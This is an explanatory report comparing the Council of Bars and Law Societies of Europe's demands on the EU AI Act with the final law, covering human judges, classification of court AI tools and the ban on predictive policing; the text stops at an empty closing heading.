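# The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE) and the EU AI Act: what it asked for and what the law says

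## The CCBE, its papers on AI and the structure of the AI Act

The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE) is an association of national lawyers' organisations from 46 countries. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it has been in force since 1 August 2024. While the EU institutions negotiated the text, the CCBE asked them to guarantee a human judge in court proceedings, to ban predictive policing (the use of data to forecast where crime will occur or who will commit it), and to let defendants and their lawyers inspect and contest the outputs of AI systems. It also objected that the law's overall design was too general for courts and police.

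### The CCBE and how it takes a position

The CCBE dates from 1960 and is based in Brussels. Its members are bars and law societies, not individual lawyers. The CCBE web page *The voice of European lawyers* puts the membership at 32 member countries and 14 associate and observer countries, with more than a million lawyers between them. The 32 are the 27 EU member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Since Brexit, the United Kingdom's membership has been restricted on matters of EU policy.

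Experts from the national delegations draft CCBE positions in specialist committees, which for AI means the IT Law Committee. The draft then goes to the Standing Committee, in which each national delegation has a seat. According to KIRP's *The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe*, a page by the Polish chamber of legal advisers, the Standing Committee meets five times a year and adopts the position papers. Under the statutes adopted in November 2022 (CCBE, 2022), France, Germany, Italy and Spain have 18 votes each and Liechtenstein has two. Decisions on policy frameworks need two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the delegations voting, while ordinary decisions need a simple majority. The statutes do not specify which rule applies to position papers.

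Whatever majority adopts it, a CCBE text has to suit bars from both common-law and civil-law countries, and from countries that differ on whether prosecutors count as judicial authorities. That may be one reason why so much of the CCBE's writing on AI stays at the level of principle.

### How the Act works

Ebers, in *Truly risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence*, summarises the Act's organising idea as "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules". The strictest rules are in Article 5, which bans a short list of practices, some with exceptions. The list includes certain forms of social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character.

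The next category is high-risk systems, which are legal only if they meet certain requirements. Most of these fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system or places it on the market. The provider has to run a risk-management process, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, make the system keep logs and design it so that a person can oversee it. The deployer, such as a court or police force that uses the system, has fewer requirements to meet. None of these requirements applies yet to the systems that concern the CCBE, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them.

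A system can be high-risk either because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III. Three of the annex's eight points matter most to the CCBE: point 6 on law enforcement, point 7 on migration, asylum and border control, and point 8 on the administration of justice and democratic processes.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. As the CCBE (2025) set out in a reply to a Commission consultation, the system must meet one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people, meaning it evaluates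 aspects of a person by automated processing of personal data, is never exempt.

The Act sets some transparency duties for AI systems below the high-risk class, such as telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot or labelling AI-generated images. It adds very few rules for other systems below that class.

An EU law opens with recitals, which are numbered explanations of what the lawmakers meant, followed by the articles. The articles, and the annexes they refer to, create duties. Recitals guide the reading of the articles, but nobody can breach a recital. A CCBE demand that appears only in a recital therefore gives its supporters an argument about how to read the law, but not a right. In its 2025 reply, for example, the CCBE read point 8 of Annex III together with recital 61 and argued that the spirit of the provision is to avoid automated decision-making in the justice system, although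 point 8 alone contains no such rule.

### From proposal to law

In the EU, only the Commission can propose a law of this kind. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of member states' governments, each agree their own version. They then negotiate a common text with the Commission in meetings called trilogues. The Commission published its draft on 21 April 2021. The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022 and the Parliament on 14 June 2023.

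The Commission's draft treated every use on the Annex III list as high-risk. Before the trilogue of October 2023, the Council of the European Union (2023) circulated a compromise that drew on its own text and the Parliament's and later became Article 6(3). Under this compromise, systems on the list would be high-risk by default unless they exceptionally posed no significant risk.

Negotiators reached a political deal on the Act late on Friday 8 December 2023, as the law firm Faegre Drinker reported in *EU AI Act Agreed* (2023). Police use of AI was disputed until the end. A civil society coalition urged lawmakers to reject attempts to legalise "dangerous and discriminatory police AI" in an open letter of the same day, published by the network EuroMed Rights (2023). The EU formally adopted the Act in spring 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August.

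### What the CCBE published, and when

The CCBE began work on AI before there was a draft Act to respond to. Its *Considerations on the Legal Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* of February 2020 covered human rights, courts, criminal justice, liability and lawyers' own practice, and outlined most of the CCBE's later demands (CCBE, 2020). The CCBE wrote the paper mainly to help its member bars answer the consultations it expected, and expressly avoided prescriptive recommendations. On courts, the paper called for a debate about "what role, if any, AI tools should play in our justice systems" and listed points for courts to consider. Under these points, the parties should be able to find out that AI was used in their case, check the data and reasoning behind an output, and contest it, and the judge should not delegate the power to decide.

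In June 2020 the CCBE responded to the Commission's White Paper on AI, the policy document that preceded the draft law. By its later account, the CCBE warned in that response that AI could undermine many of the foundations of justice, and it argued for rules fitted to particular sectors and uses rather than a general law.

The Standing Committee adopted the main paper in Brussels on 8 October 2021. In it the CCBE (2021) asked for changes to the bans, high-risk list and transparency duties in the Commission's draft, and for separate rules on liability. It welcomed the existence of a list of prohibited practices and the high-risk label for police, border and court systems. On 6 October the European Parliament had passed a resolution on AI in criminal law with several of the same demands. In an interview that the CCBE (2021) printed in its newsletter, Jiří Novák, the chair of the IT Law Committee,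 called that resolution of paramount importance for the next steps. He added that the committee would keep following the legislative process and planned to respond to it.

Two shorter texts followed. In March 2022 the CCBE joined civil society organisations in a statement calling for a ban on predictive and profiling systems in policing and criminal justice. On 25 May 2023, twenty days before the Parliament's vote, the CCBE (2023) issued a statement on AI in the justice system and law enforcement. In it, the CCBE repeated the call for a human judge and asked regulators to turn ethical principles into operational rules for each use. The CCBE addressed the statement to national, European and international authorities in general and proposed no amendment to the Act.

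At the end of that statement, the CCBE listed its policy papers on AI. Only two, the position paper and the joint statement, date from after the Commission's proposal. The CCBE's *Position Papers*, a running list on its website, includes the October 2021 paper but nothing else on the Act from 2022, 2023 or early 2024. Goldsmith (2025), in *The impact of Digitalisation of Justice in the EU*, a survey for the European Lawyers Foundation, also names only one CCBE position paper on the Act. No public letter from the CCBE to the trilogue negotiators has come to light. One may still exist, since the website list omits statements such as those of 2022 and 2023. The CCBE may also have lobbied in meetings that left no written record.

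On the public record, the CCBE commented in detail on the Commission's draft but not on any later version. It published no position on the Article 6(3) exemption while lawmakers were writing it, although the exemption determines which court and police tools are not subject to the high-risk duties.

### One general law or rules for justice

The Act is horizontal, meaning that the same scheme covers hiring software, credit scoring and courtrooms. The CCBE regretted that choice in 2021. It argued that a horizontal, risk-based scheme can give the impression that using AI raises no problem as long as the system meets the listed technical requirements. Its example was a trial in which a judge relies on an AI output that the parties have no chance to examine, discuss or object to. Such a trial would be unfair even if the provider had documented the system perfectly. The CCBE wanted the general law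 to include provisions on justice aimed at particular dangers in particular situations. It did not ask the Commission to abandon the risk-based approach.

The EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board, shared the CCBE's worry. In a joint opinion of June 2021, which the CCBE quoted, they wrote that the draft lacked words of caution and that readers could take it as approval of high-risk systems, even unproven ones.

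In recital 41 of its draft, the Commission warned against treating a high-risk classification as a sign that the use of a system is lawful under other EU law or under national law. The lawmakers kept the passage as recital 63 of the final Act. The CCBE did not discuss it, though it quoted the recital just before it. The passage rules out the crudest version of the fear, because a police force whose software breaches data protection law cannot defend itself by pointing out that the provider has met every duty in the AI Act.

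Recital 63 answers only part of the CCBE's concern, because it refers to limits set by other laws and adds none of its own. The CCBE had in mind cases where neither data protection law nor national procedure has a rule on a given courtroom tool, which leaves mainly the Act's technical duties.

The CCBE had also asked for an explicit statement that the Act does not prevent further restrictions or bans on AI in the field of justice, including criminal investigations. The final Act has similar clauses for other subjects: Article 2(11) lets member states adopt rules more favourable to workers, and Article 5(5) lets them adopt stricter laws on remote biometric identification. It has no such clause for courts, and under recital 1 member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises it. A government that wanted to keep a class of AI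 tools out of its courts would probably argue that it was regulating judicial procedure rather than AI systems. That argument might well succeed, but the clause the CCBE requested would have made it unnecessary.

There is still a serious case for the general law. Providers sell the same software to courts, hospitals and insurers, and a single set of definitions and duties means they don't have to follow different rules for each customer. CCIA Europe (2023), a technology industry association, argued for clear rules that put the strictest requirements on truly high-risk applications, whatever the technology, and warned against regulatory overlap. The employers' federation BusinessEurope had welcomed the risk-based approach in October 2021. Both represent companies that would bear the cost of extra rules, so their support is unsurprising. Novák himself compared the proposal, without complaint,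 to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which is also a general law and applies to most of what courts and lawyers do.

The limits of EU power are also a reason to regulate AI in courts through the AI Act rather than a separate statute. Goldsmith notes that the EU's legislation on the digitalisation of justice reaches only cross-border matters, because EU competence stops there. The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, so it also covers AI systems used in purely domestic trials. A separate EU statute on AI in court proceedings might have suited trials better but applied to far fewer of them. This argument is weaker against the CCBE's actual request for tailored provisions within the Act.

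Lawyers were also divided on the design. The German Bar Association (Deutscher Anwaltverein, DAV) published its own paper on 25 November 2021, seven weeks after the CCBE's. Pingen (2022), in *DAV Position Paper on Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal*, reports that the DAV welcomed the risk-based approach but objected that simply dividing systems into high-risk and other left too little room for levels in between.

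The two organisations held similar views on particular uses of AI. The DAV regretted that the draft banned neither AI systems that take judicial decisions independently nor predictive policing. It joined the CCBE's call to keep AI out of migration and border control until independent assessors had checked it against human rights standards. It also recommended detailed principles and guidelines for AI in the justice system. The DAV accepted the general scheme and the CCBE accepted it with regret, but both wanted more bans and more detail for the courts than the Commission had proposed.

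The Commission is now due to provide some of that detail in guidelines. Article 6(5) required it to explain the high-risk rules by 2 February 2026, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, and the CCBE submitted thirteen examples from courts and arbitration. According to Goldsmith, the Commission has also promised to identify where the EU can support the use of AI in justice, possibly with dedicated guidelines on whether, for what purpose and how to use such tools. The CCBE had asked for provisions in the Act itself, which would bind courts, unlike guidelines of this kind.

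## AI used by judges and courts

The CCBE's most far-reaching request was that the Act ban automated decision-making in the field of justice. In its 2021 position paper, the CCBE wanted the ban to cover both systems that decide cases alone and systems whose drafts a judge might be tempted to sign uncritically, since it regarded signing in this way as automated decision-making in practice.

The CCBE held that a judge must not delegate any part of the power to decide to an AI tool, and it derived from this a right to a human judge at every stage of the proceedings. Under its proposals, a judge who relied partly on an AI output would have to justify the use of the tool in the judgment and explain why its results were relevant, and courts would have to disregard outputs that nobody could explain. The CCBE also wanted point 8 of Annex III, the entry on courts, to define "judicial authority" and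 to drop the words "concrete set of facts".

### The case for a human judge

Jiří Novák defended the right in his interview for the CCBE newsletter in autumn 2021. He called it a new right, or perhaps an old one that nobody had needed to define. He argued that AI systems learn from past data, while the law has to respond to new situations. Courts now read the word "correspondence" in the European Convention on Human Rights far more broadly than its drafters could have imagined seventy years earlier. He also argued that judges shape the rules they apply. If AI systems judged, he said, "the moral rules of human behaviour will no longer be determined by humans".

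The argument from past data depends on what AI systems can do, and Novák accepted that a future system might establish facts and apply the law properly. The argument about who shapes the law would apply even to a system that judged better than any person. But it does not support everything the CCBE asked for, because most cases do not develop the law, and a state could keep human judges for new questions and appeals and automate the rest.

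Novák said that automated decisions on parking or speeding tickets "may not be so worrying", because many European cities already process such offences with algorithms. The position paper contains no exception for small matters. The two positions are compatible if the ticket is an administrative decision that the driver can challenge before a human judge, though Novák did not say this explicitly.

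He also granted that AI might decide disputes far more quickly than judges, and perhaps better, because it would lack an individual judge's peculiar worldview. He expected courts to adopt AI wherever possible because they need to streamline proceedings, for example by using it to analyse case law. The position paper answered that courts should welcome changes that at least do not worsen the quality of justice, but that fundamental rights may not be sacrificed for savings. The programme of the CCBE's *Digital Justice and Fundamental Rights* (2026), an event held in Strasbourg on 20 November, included a panel on the same conflict, titled "Efficiency vs. Fundamental Rights?". The two are not always opposed, however. The European Convention guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time, so a court that uses AI to clear a backlog may be protecting a fundamental right as well as saving money.

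The fear that judges will rubber-stamp AI drafts is the more practical part of the CCBE's case, and bars still share it. *Norska advokatsamfundet om AI* (Gräsberg, 2026) reports that the Norwegian bar warned in a consultation response that judges who use AI may show "automation bias", the tendency to lean on a machine's suggestion. The CCBE's paper offered no evidence of how often judges defer to drafts. Judges in many countries already sign drafts that clerks prepare, and the CCBE did not explain why an AI draft is more dangerous. The best answer is probably that a judge can question a clerk about the reasoning and hold the clerk responsible for it.

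### What the Act guarantees

The Act does not ban automated judgments. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, and none concerns decisions by courts. According to Novák, the Parliament's resolution of October 2021 called for a ban on using AI to propose judicial decisions. But the Parliament did not add such a ban to Article 5 when it adopted its position on the Act in 2023.

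The Parliament instead added a sentence to the recital on courts. In the final text, recital 61 says that AI tools can support judges' power to decide but should not replace it, and that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Neither the Commission's draft recital nor the Council's had anything similar. But the idea came from the Commission, which had used almost the same words in a December 2020 communication on digital justice. The CCBE quoted those words in its paper.

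The CCBE wanted the entire process of reaching a judicial decision to remain human, including the steps before the final one. But under recital 61 of the AI Act, an AI system may sift the evidence, find the law and draft the reasons, provided that a person makes the final decision.

No article of the Act gives a litigant the right to a decision by a human judge. The nearest binding rule is Article 14, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the person overseeing it can stay alert to automation bias and disregard or override the output. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the court, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties will apply to the systems in Annex III only from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). In its 2025 consultation reply, the CCBE said that the people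 in charge also need enough time and information to reach their own assessment, a condition that Article 14 leaves out. The Act also does not require judges to mention AI in the reasons for a judgment.

Litigants may find more help in Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. It does not protect companies, and a separate directive governs criminal proceedings. The CCBE also doubted in 2025 that Article 22 would help where a judge formally takes the decision. But in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A litigant could argue the same about a draft judgment, though it is uncertain whether that argument would succeed. The CCBE asked the Commission to clarify how the GDPR and the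 AI Act interact.

The right to a human judge may also exist already in constitutional law. On 29 October 2021, the Austrian bar, ÖRAK, took this view in its comments on the Commission's draft. *Stellungnahme zum Vorschlag für eine Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften* (ÖRAK, 2021) equates this right with the established right to one's lawful judge. ÖRAK therefore proposed a recital stating that the regulation did not affect the right, but the lawmakers did not adopt that wording. In comments on the Commission's future priorities for digital justice, the CCBE (2024) again asked that judicial decision-making remain human-driven, with judges taking full responsibility.

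### The dispute over a "concrete set of facts"

The Commission's draft of point 8 covered systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and the law, and to apply the law to a "concrete set of facts". The CCBE objected that the facts of a case often change during proceedings, so lawmakers would have to say at which stage a "concrete set of facts" existed and a court could start using AI. It also found it unclear whether the facts had to be concrete before a court could use AI at all. It called the passage an exception and recommended deleting it, so that no AI system could apply the law to a concrete set of facts.

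This misreads Annex III. Point 8 lists uses that are subject to the Act's high-risk duties, and does not permit anything the Act would otherwise forbid. A use that is neither on the list nor banned by Article 5 is free of those duties. Suppose a court buys software that takes facts the judge has already established and calculates a maintenance payment under the statute. The phrase requires the software's provider to meet the high-risk duties. If it were deleted, the court could still use the software, but the provider could probably ignore all of those duties.

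The CCBE also wanted Article 5 to ban automated decisions, which would have closed part of this gap, and it presumably meant the two demands to work together. The ban would have covered systems that make decisions or produce drafts a judge could simply sign. But it would not clearly have covered a tool that suggests how a precedent applies to the case and leaves the judge to write the decision.

The effect of the deletion also depends on how the word "and" between the two activities is read. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats the activities as alternatives, so a system that helps with either one is on the high-risk list. On that reading, most drafting software would have stayed on the list after the deletion because it also interprets facts and law. If a system had to help with both, deleting the second activity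 would have added systems to the list, because research and interpretation alone would then have been enough. On either reading, the deletion would not have created the prohibition that the CCBE wanted.

ÖRAK proposed keeping the phrase but adding to the recital that assistance in applying the law "excludes any decision making or drafting of decisions". The CCBE asked for a similar clarification of the word "assist" in both the recital and point 8. As a statement of principle, this is better than deleting the phrase, but it has a similar flaw, because if drafting a judgment is not "assistance", a provider can argue that drafting software is not on a list of systems that assist. The clarification also needed a ban in Article 5.

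The lawmakers kept the phrase in every version but changed the wording around it. The Council's 2022 text dropped "researching", which would have taken pure research tools off the list. It also covered systems used by a judicial authority or on its behalf. In 2023 the Parliament restored "researching" and added administrative bodies and alternative dispute resolution (procedures such as arbitration that settle disputes outside court). The final point 8(a) covers research, systems used on a court's behalf and alternative dispute resolution, but not administrative bodies.

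### Who counts as a judicial authority

The Act defines "law enforcement authority" but not "judicial authority". In 2021 the CCBE warned that the same omission had already caused litigation over the European Arrest Warrant, which lets a judicial authority in one member state have a suspect arrested in another. It cited two judgments of November 2016, *Poltorak* and *Kovalkovas*, in which the Court of Justice held that "judicial authority" has a single meaning throughout the EU. The term can cover judges and other authorities that take part in administering justice, but the court held that it did not cover the Swedish police board in *Poltorak* or the Lithuanian justice ministry in *Kovalkovas*.

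The European Commission's draft guidelines generally place prosecutors under point 6, on law enforcement. Prosecutors may also be judicial authorities under point 8, depending on their institutional independence and what they use the AI system for. The Commission cites case law on arrest warrants, including a 2019 ruling that German prosecutors did not count as judicial authorities because justice ministers could influence their decisions.

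The same software may therefore fall under point 8 in one country but not in another. The CCBE wanted to prevent this kind of divergence, but its own solution, a definition based on the court's case law, would not have done so because it would also have depended on how independent each country's prosecutors are.

### Which court tools are high-risk

In September 2025, the CCBE sent the Commission thirteen examples of AI use. It considered four of them high-risk and eight not high-risk, and was unsure about one. The Commission's draft guidelines, published eight months later, cover many of the same uses.

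| Use | CCBE, 2025 | European Commission, 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Court searches for case law | High-risk | Usually not; high-risk if the system selects precedents by analysing the facts of the case |
| Judge has own draft proofread | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| AI drafts a judgment for the judge to review | High-risk | High-risk |
| Prosecutor has evidence ranked for a request to a judge | High-risk, at least where prosecutors are judicial authorities | No matching example; under point 8, depends on the prosecutor's independence and the system's purpose |
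| Court-appointed expert prepares a report with AI | High-risk | May be high-risk if the expert works under the court's mandate |
| Lawyer drafts a court filing | Not high-risk | Outside point 8 |

The CCBE and the Commission agree that systems that draft judgments are high-risk. The Commission adds that human involvement does not change the purpose for which a provider intends a system, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class simply by requiring a judge to review the draft. The Commission's examples include software that drafts decisions in small claims and payment orders from templates and case data. The CCBE wanted to ban something close to this in 2021, but the Act allows it under conditions.

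The clearest disagreement is about case-law search. The CCBE conceded that the Article 6(3) exemptions for narrow procedural and preparatory tasks might cover it, but argued that it should be high-risk anyway. A search tool may invent citations or misstate a rule. A judge may also rely on sources that the parties never see and so cannot answer, which is most harmful where they have no right of appeal. This second danger is real, but the high-risk label would do little to prevent it, because a judge can rely on a printed commentary in the same way. The remedy is a procedural rule requiring courts to disclose their research.

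The Commission treats search slightly inconsistently. In one paragraph, it puts advanced search tools generally outside point 8 because they retrieve information and do not interpret it. In a later example, it puts a case-law database with natural-language search and automatic summaries inside point 8, then exempts it because it performs a narrow procedural task. Providers have to document why an exemption applies, but not why a system falls outside point 8 altogether. Under either approach, the word "researching", which the Parliament had restored, has little effect.

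The Commission also has little concern about software that builds a chronology from the evidence in a case, because it regards this as organising the material without evaluating it. That is plausible when the documents are consistent, but if two of them give different dates for the same event, the system has to choose one or flag the conflict. In the CCBE's example, which involves more evaluation, a system ranks investigative material by its estimated probative value, and a prosecutor submits the selection to a judge to obtain precautionary measures. The CCBE opposed any exemption in this case because the selection would directly influence the judge's decision.

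The CCBE was just as strict about court-appointed experts, because judges rely on their reports, which often determine the outcome. The Commission broadly agrees, provided that the expert works on the court's instructions and under its responsibility. Both consider party-appointed experts to be outside point 8.

### The lenient reading for lawyers

The CCBE relied mainly on the Act's wording when it considered lawyers' own tools. It argued that point 8 does not apply to a lawyer who drafts a complaint with AI, because the lawyer is not using the system on the court's behalf. It gave the same answer for a lawyer who unknowingly files invented case law, although it had listed invented citations among the reasons for treating a court's search tool as high-risk.

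The CCBE gave a good reason for the difference when discussing party-appointed experts. The opposing lawyer will examine whatever a party submits, and the court will read it with the usual scepticism. Nobody can check a judge's private research in this way. The safeguard is weaker when the opponent has no lawyer or the court is too busy to look up the citations, but the CCBE's reading of the text is sound, and the Commission has adopted it in the draft.

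The CCBE's fallback argument is much less convincing. It wrote that even if point 8 did cover lawyers, drafting a complaint would be exempt as a narrow procedural or preparatory task. But a complaint sets out the facts and legal basis of a claim, which is much more than a case-law search, and the CCBE had been unwilling to let courts use the same exemptions for case-law searches. Its members also have an interest in the answer, since high-risk duties would probably raise the price of the software they buy.

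Bankruptcy trustees are a borderline case. In one example, a court appoints a lawyer as trustee, and the lawyer uses AI to recommend whether the court should start proceedings to disqualify a company's former managers. The CCBE considered this use not high-risk because the trustee does not act on behalf of the court, but it admitted that it had not established the position in all 27 member states. However, the trustee, like a court-appointed expert, is given the task by the court and advises it on a decision with serious consequences for individuals. Some trustees might well be covered under the Commission's test, which looks at the court's mandate and control.

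Neither list of examples makes clear what happens when a judge drafts a judgment with an ordinary chatbot. Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, and a general chatbot may have no judicial purpose. Under Article 25, a deployer who uses such a system for a high-risk purpose can become its provider, with all of a provider's duties, but it is hard to imagine a single judge or a small court fulfilling them. ÖRAK had already asked in 2021 for further safeguards against courts using software that was not meant for them.

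The CCBE's preference for human decisions is also weaker outside the courts. In one of its examples, the parties to an arbitration let an AI system interpret the facts and the law and determine the outcome, then ask the tribunal to turn the result into an award enforceable in every country that has joined the New York Convention on arbitration. The CCBE considered this not high-risk, because the tribunal does not use the system and parties may settle however they like, even by flipping a coin. This is consistent with its preference for human decisions if parties can waive the right to a human judge, but the CCBE has not said that they can. The Commission's draft covers systems intended for dispute resolution bodies whose procedures have legal effects for the parties, but it does not cover this arrangement explicitly.

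The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and invited comments until 23 June, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, notes that there is no formal timetable for adoption and that the final guidelines will not be binding. No final version or CCBE reply to the draft has been found. Arbitration institutions organised a joint response. Their draft letter, in Wolters Kluwer's *Joint Cross-Institutional Initiative on the Draft EU Guidelines*, addresses the Commission's treatment of them as dispute resolution bodies, and the organisers were inviting others to join until 20 July.

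## Bans sought on predictive policing, biometric identification and social scoring

In its 2021 position paper, the CCBE argued that a fair trial begins with a fair investigation. It wanted the Act to exclude AI tools for predictive policing and for estimating the risk of future offences, whether in bail, sentencing and parole decisions or more generally during prosecution and trial. It also wanted a ban on all social scoring, a halt to biometric identification until the technology fully respected fundamental rights, and a ban or moratorium on automated technology at borders.

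### The case against predicting crime

The CCBE first argues that crime statistics reflect where the police have been active, because the police find more offences where they look harder. If they watch one community more closely than another, a tool trained on their records will rate that community as more criminal.

Suppose that people commit 1,000 offences a year in each of two hypothetical districts, Northside and Southside, and that each patrol uncovers ten of them. The police send 30 patrols to Northside and 10 to Southside, so they record 300 offences in Northside and 100 in Southside. A tool trained on these records rates Northside as three times as risky. If the police then divide their 40 patrols in proportion to the ratings, they send 30 and 10 again, and the next year's records seem to confirm the prediction. If they instead move five patrols from Southside to Northside, they record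 350 offences in Northside and 50 in Southside, a ratio of seven to one, although both districts still have the same number of offences.

The example assumes that the police learn of offences only through patrols. That is roughly true of drug possession, but victims often report burglaries and car thefts, so a tool trained on those reports would probably be less distorted. The CCBE did not distinguish between types of offence.

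The CCBE also objected to applying group statistics to individuals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 of every 100 people with a certain profile reoffend. The tool gives all 100 the same score, including the 70 who will not reoffend. In the CCBE's view, this calculation replaces the individual assessment that criminal justice requires. Some tools also use personal data unconnected with the alleged offence, or count how often the police have suspected someone, even if no court ever convicted them. An innocent Northside resident is more likely to have a record of police suspicion because the police patrol there more often.

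The CCBE concluded that these tools can undermine the presumption of innocence, because the police treat a person as a suspect based on inferences about a wider group. This argument is convincing where the police act before there is evidence of any offence. It is less convincing for parole, where a court has already convicted the person, and for bail, where the law often requires the judge to estimate whether the accused will offend again. A judge without software also bases that estimate partly on experience of similar defendants, and may be just as biased. For bail and parole, the CCBE's case therefore depends more on the quality of the data and on whether the defence can challenge the score.

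### The joint statement of March 2022

The CCBE repeated the demand in a joint statement published on 1 March 2022 by a coalition led by Fair Trials, a criminal justice campaign group, and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations. The signatories asked the Council, the Parliament and national governments to add predictive and profiling systems in law enforcement and criminal justice to the prohibited practices in Article 5. They explicitly included systems that assess groups and places as well as individuals. The full text is in the European Criminal Bar Association's copy, *Civil society calls on the EU to prohibit predictive and profiling AI*.

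The CCBE had said in its paper that several predictive systems reflected bias. The coalition went further, saying that discrimination was so ingrained that "all such systems will reinforce such outcomes". If that is right, better data cannot solve the problem and only a ban can. But the coalition gave no evidence in its statement that this is true of all such systems, and referred readers to longer reports for case studies.

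Most of the signatories were human rights, digital rights and anti-racism groups, among them Human Rights Watch, Access Now and Statewatch. Published counts differ. Two days after the launch, the Law Society of Ireland's *Call for ban on use of AI systems in law enforcement* (2022) gave the number as 41, including the CCBE. The ECBA's copy lists 45 names, and Pingen's *45 Civil Society Organisations Call for Prohibition of Predictive and Profiling AI* (2022), published in late April, gives the same number. Fair Trials' *EU must ban predictive AI systems in policing and criminal justice* counts Fair Trials, EDRi and 49 others, or 51 in total. None of these pages explains the difference, but organisations probably kept signing after the launch. The ECBA (2022), for instance, announced its support on 16 March.

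The coalition followed the statement with a longer paper, EDRi's *Prohibit predictive and profiling AI systems in law enforcement and criminal justice* (2022). The CCBE is not among the seven organisations credited with drafting or supporting it.

### The governments' case and the compromise

The Parliament moved towards the coalition's position. Its October 2021 resolution had already called for a ban on AI for predictive policing, as the CCBE's newsletter noted. In spring 2022, a draft parliamentary report on the Act proposed banning individual risk assessments. Access Now's *EU Parliament’s Draft Of AI Act* welcomed this but criticised the draft for omitting predictions about places and groups. By May 2023, the Parliament's draft ban covered predictive policing "based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour", according to techyes' *Eu ai act draft approved prohibitions surveillance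 predictive policing*.

The governments' position of December 2022 contained no such ban. They argued that police should have some room to use AI because some uses protect people from serious harm and strict conditions can contain the risks. The same reasoning appears in the recitals of the final Act, which the Council of the European Union and the Parliament adopted. Under Recital 33, live facial recognition is acceptable where it is strictly necessary for a substantial public interest that outweighs the risks, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Under Recital 42, software may still use known trafficking routes to predict where smugglers hide drugs, or suspicious transactions to detect fraud by companies.

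The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) point out that predictive policing can help police forces with scarce resources work more efficiently and act earlier. Without software, a senior officer will probably use the same crime records to decide where to send patrols, so a ban on the tool would not remove the bias in the data. However, the officer may know where patrols were sent last year and allow for the effect on the records.

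The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note to national ambassadors on the final deal, described the outcome as "a limited and targeted ban on individual predictive policing". According to the note, the deal kept every police exception in the Council's revised negotiating mandate, including permission to start testing high-risk systems in real conditions without prior authorisation. In return, the governments accepted that data protection authorities, or bodies designated under the same rules, would supervise high-risk police systems. The Act does not apply to national security.

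### What the Act bans and leaves in use

Article 5(1)(d) prohibits AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a criminal offence based solely on profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Recital 42 gives nationality, place of residence, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. It does not fully bind Ireland and Denmark, which have opt-outs from parts of EU police and justice law.

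The scope of the ban depends largely on the word "solely". The European Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, say that any other element in the assessment must be "real, substantial and meaningful" to take a system outside the ban. On that reading, a police force cannot avoid the ban by adding a token fact to a profile. The Commission says the ban probably covers a tool that rates children's risk of future offending by the risk levels of their siblings, friends and parents. The ban would also normally cover a tax authority's tool that uses dual nationality, place of birth and number of children to look for potential criminals.

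The Commission is more lenient about bail and parole. It says the ban does not cover a tool that helps decide on a prisoner's early release, provided that the profile only supports a human assessment of past offences and behaviour relevant to rehabilitation. It also exempts a tool that helps a judge decide on pre-trial detention and is trained on the criminal histories of people in similar cases and on factors such as age group, income and employment status.

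The detention example is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 5(1)(d). The factors resemble the characteristics in recital 42. The exception concerns a person's involvement in a criminal activity, but the judge is partly considering a possible future offence. The Commission may reason that the judge also considers facts from the case itself. If courts accept this, the ban will have little effect on bail, sentencing and parole, which the CCBE specifically asked it to cover.

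Individual risk tools that the police may still use are high-risk under point 6(d) of Annex III, which covers assessments of the risk of offending or reoffending that do not rest solely on profiling, and assessments of personality traits or past criminal behaviour. Point 6 also lists lie detectors and tools that estimate a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, evaluate the reliability of evidence, or profile people during investigations. Those that profile people do not qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption, but the high-risk duties will not apply to them until December 2027.

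The Act covers predictions about places less fully. The Commission considers them outside the ban in principle because they do not assess a specific individual. Its examples include software that scores areas of a city for burglary or knife crime so that the police can decide where to patrol. Point 6 does not list such software either. A lawyer could argue that a crime map assesses the past behaviour of "groups" under point 6(d), but the argument is uncertain. The tool in the Northside example is therefore probably neither banned nor high-risk, although patrols and records reinforce each other most directly in this kind of system. The Commission would treat the system as one that assesses a person only if the police used the district's score to profile a resident.

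### The CCBE's answers in 2025

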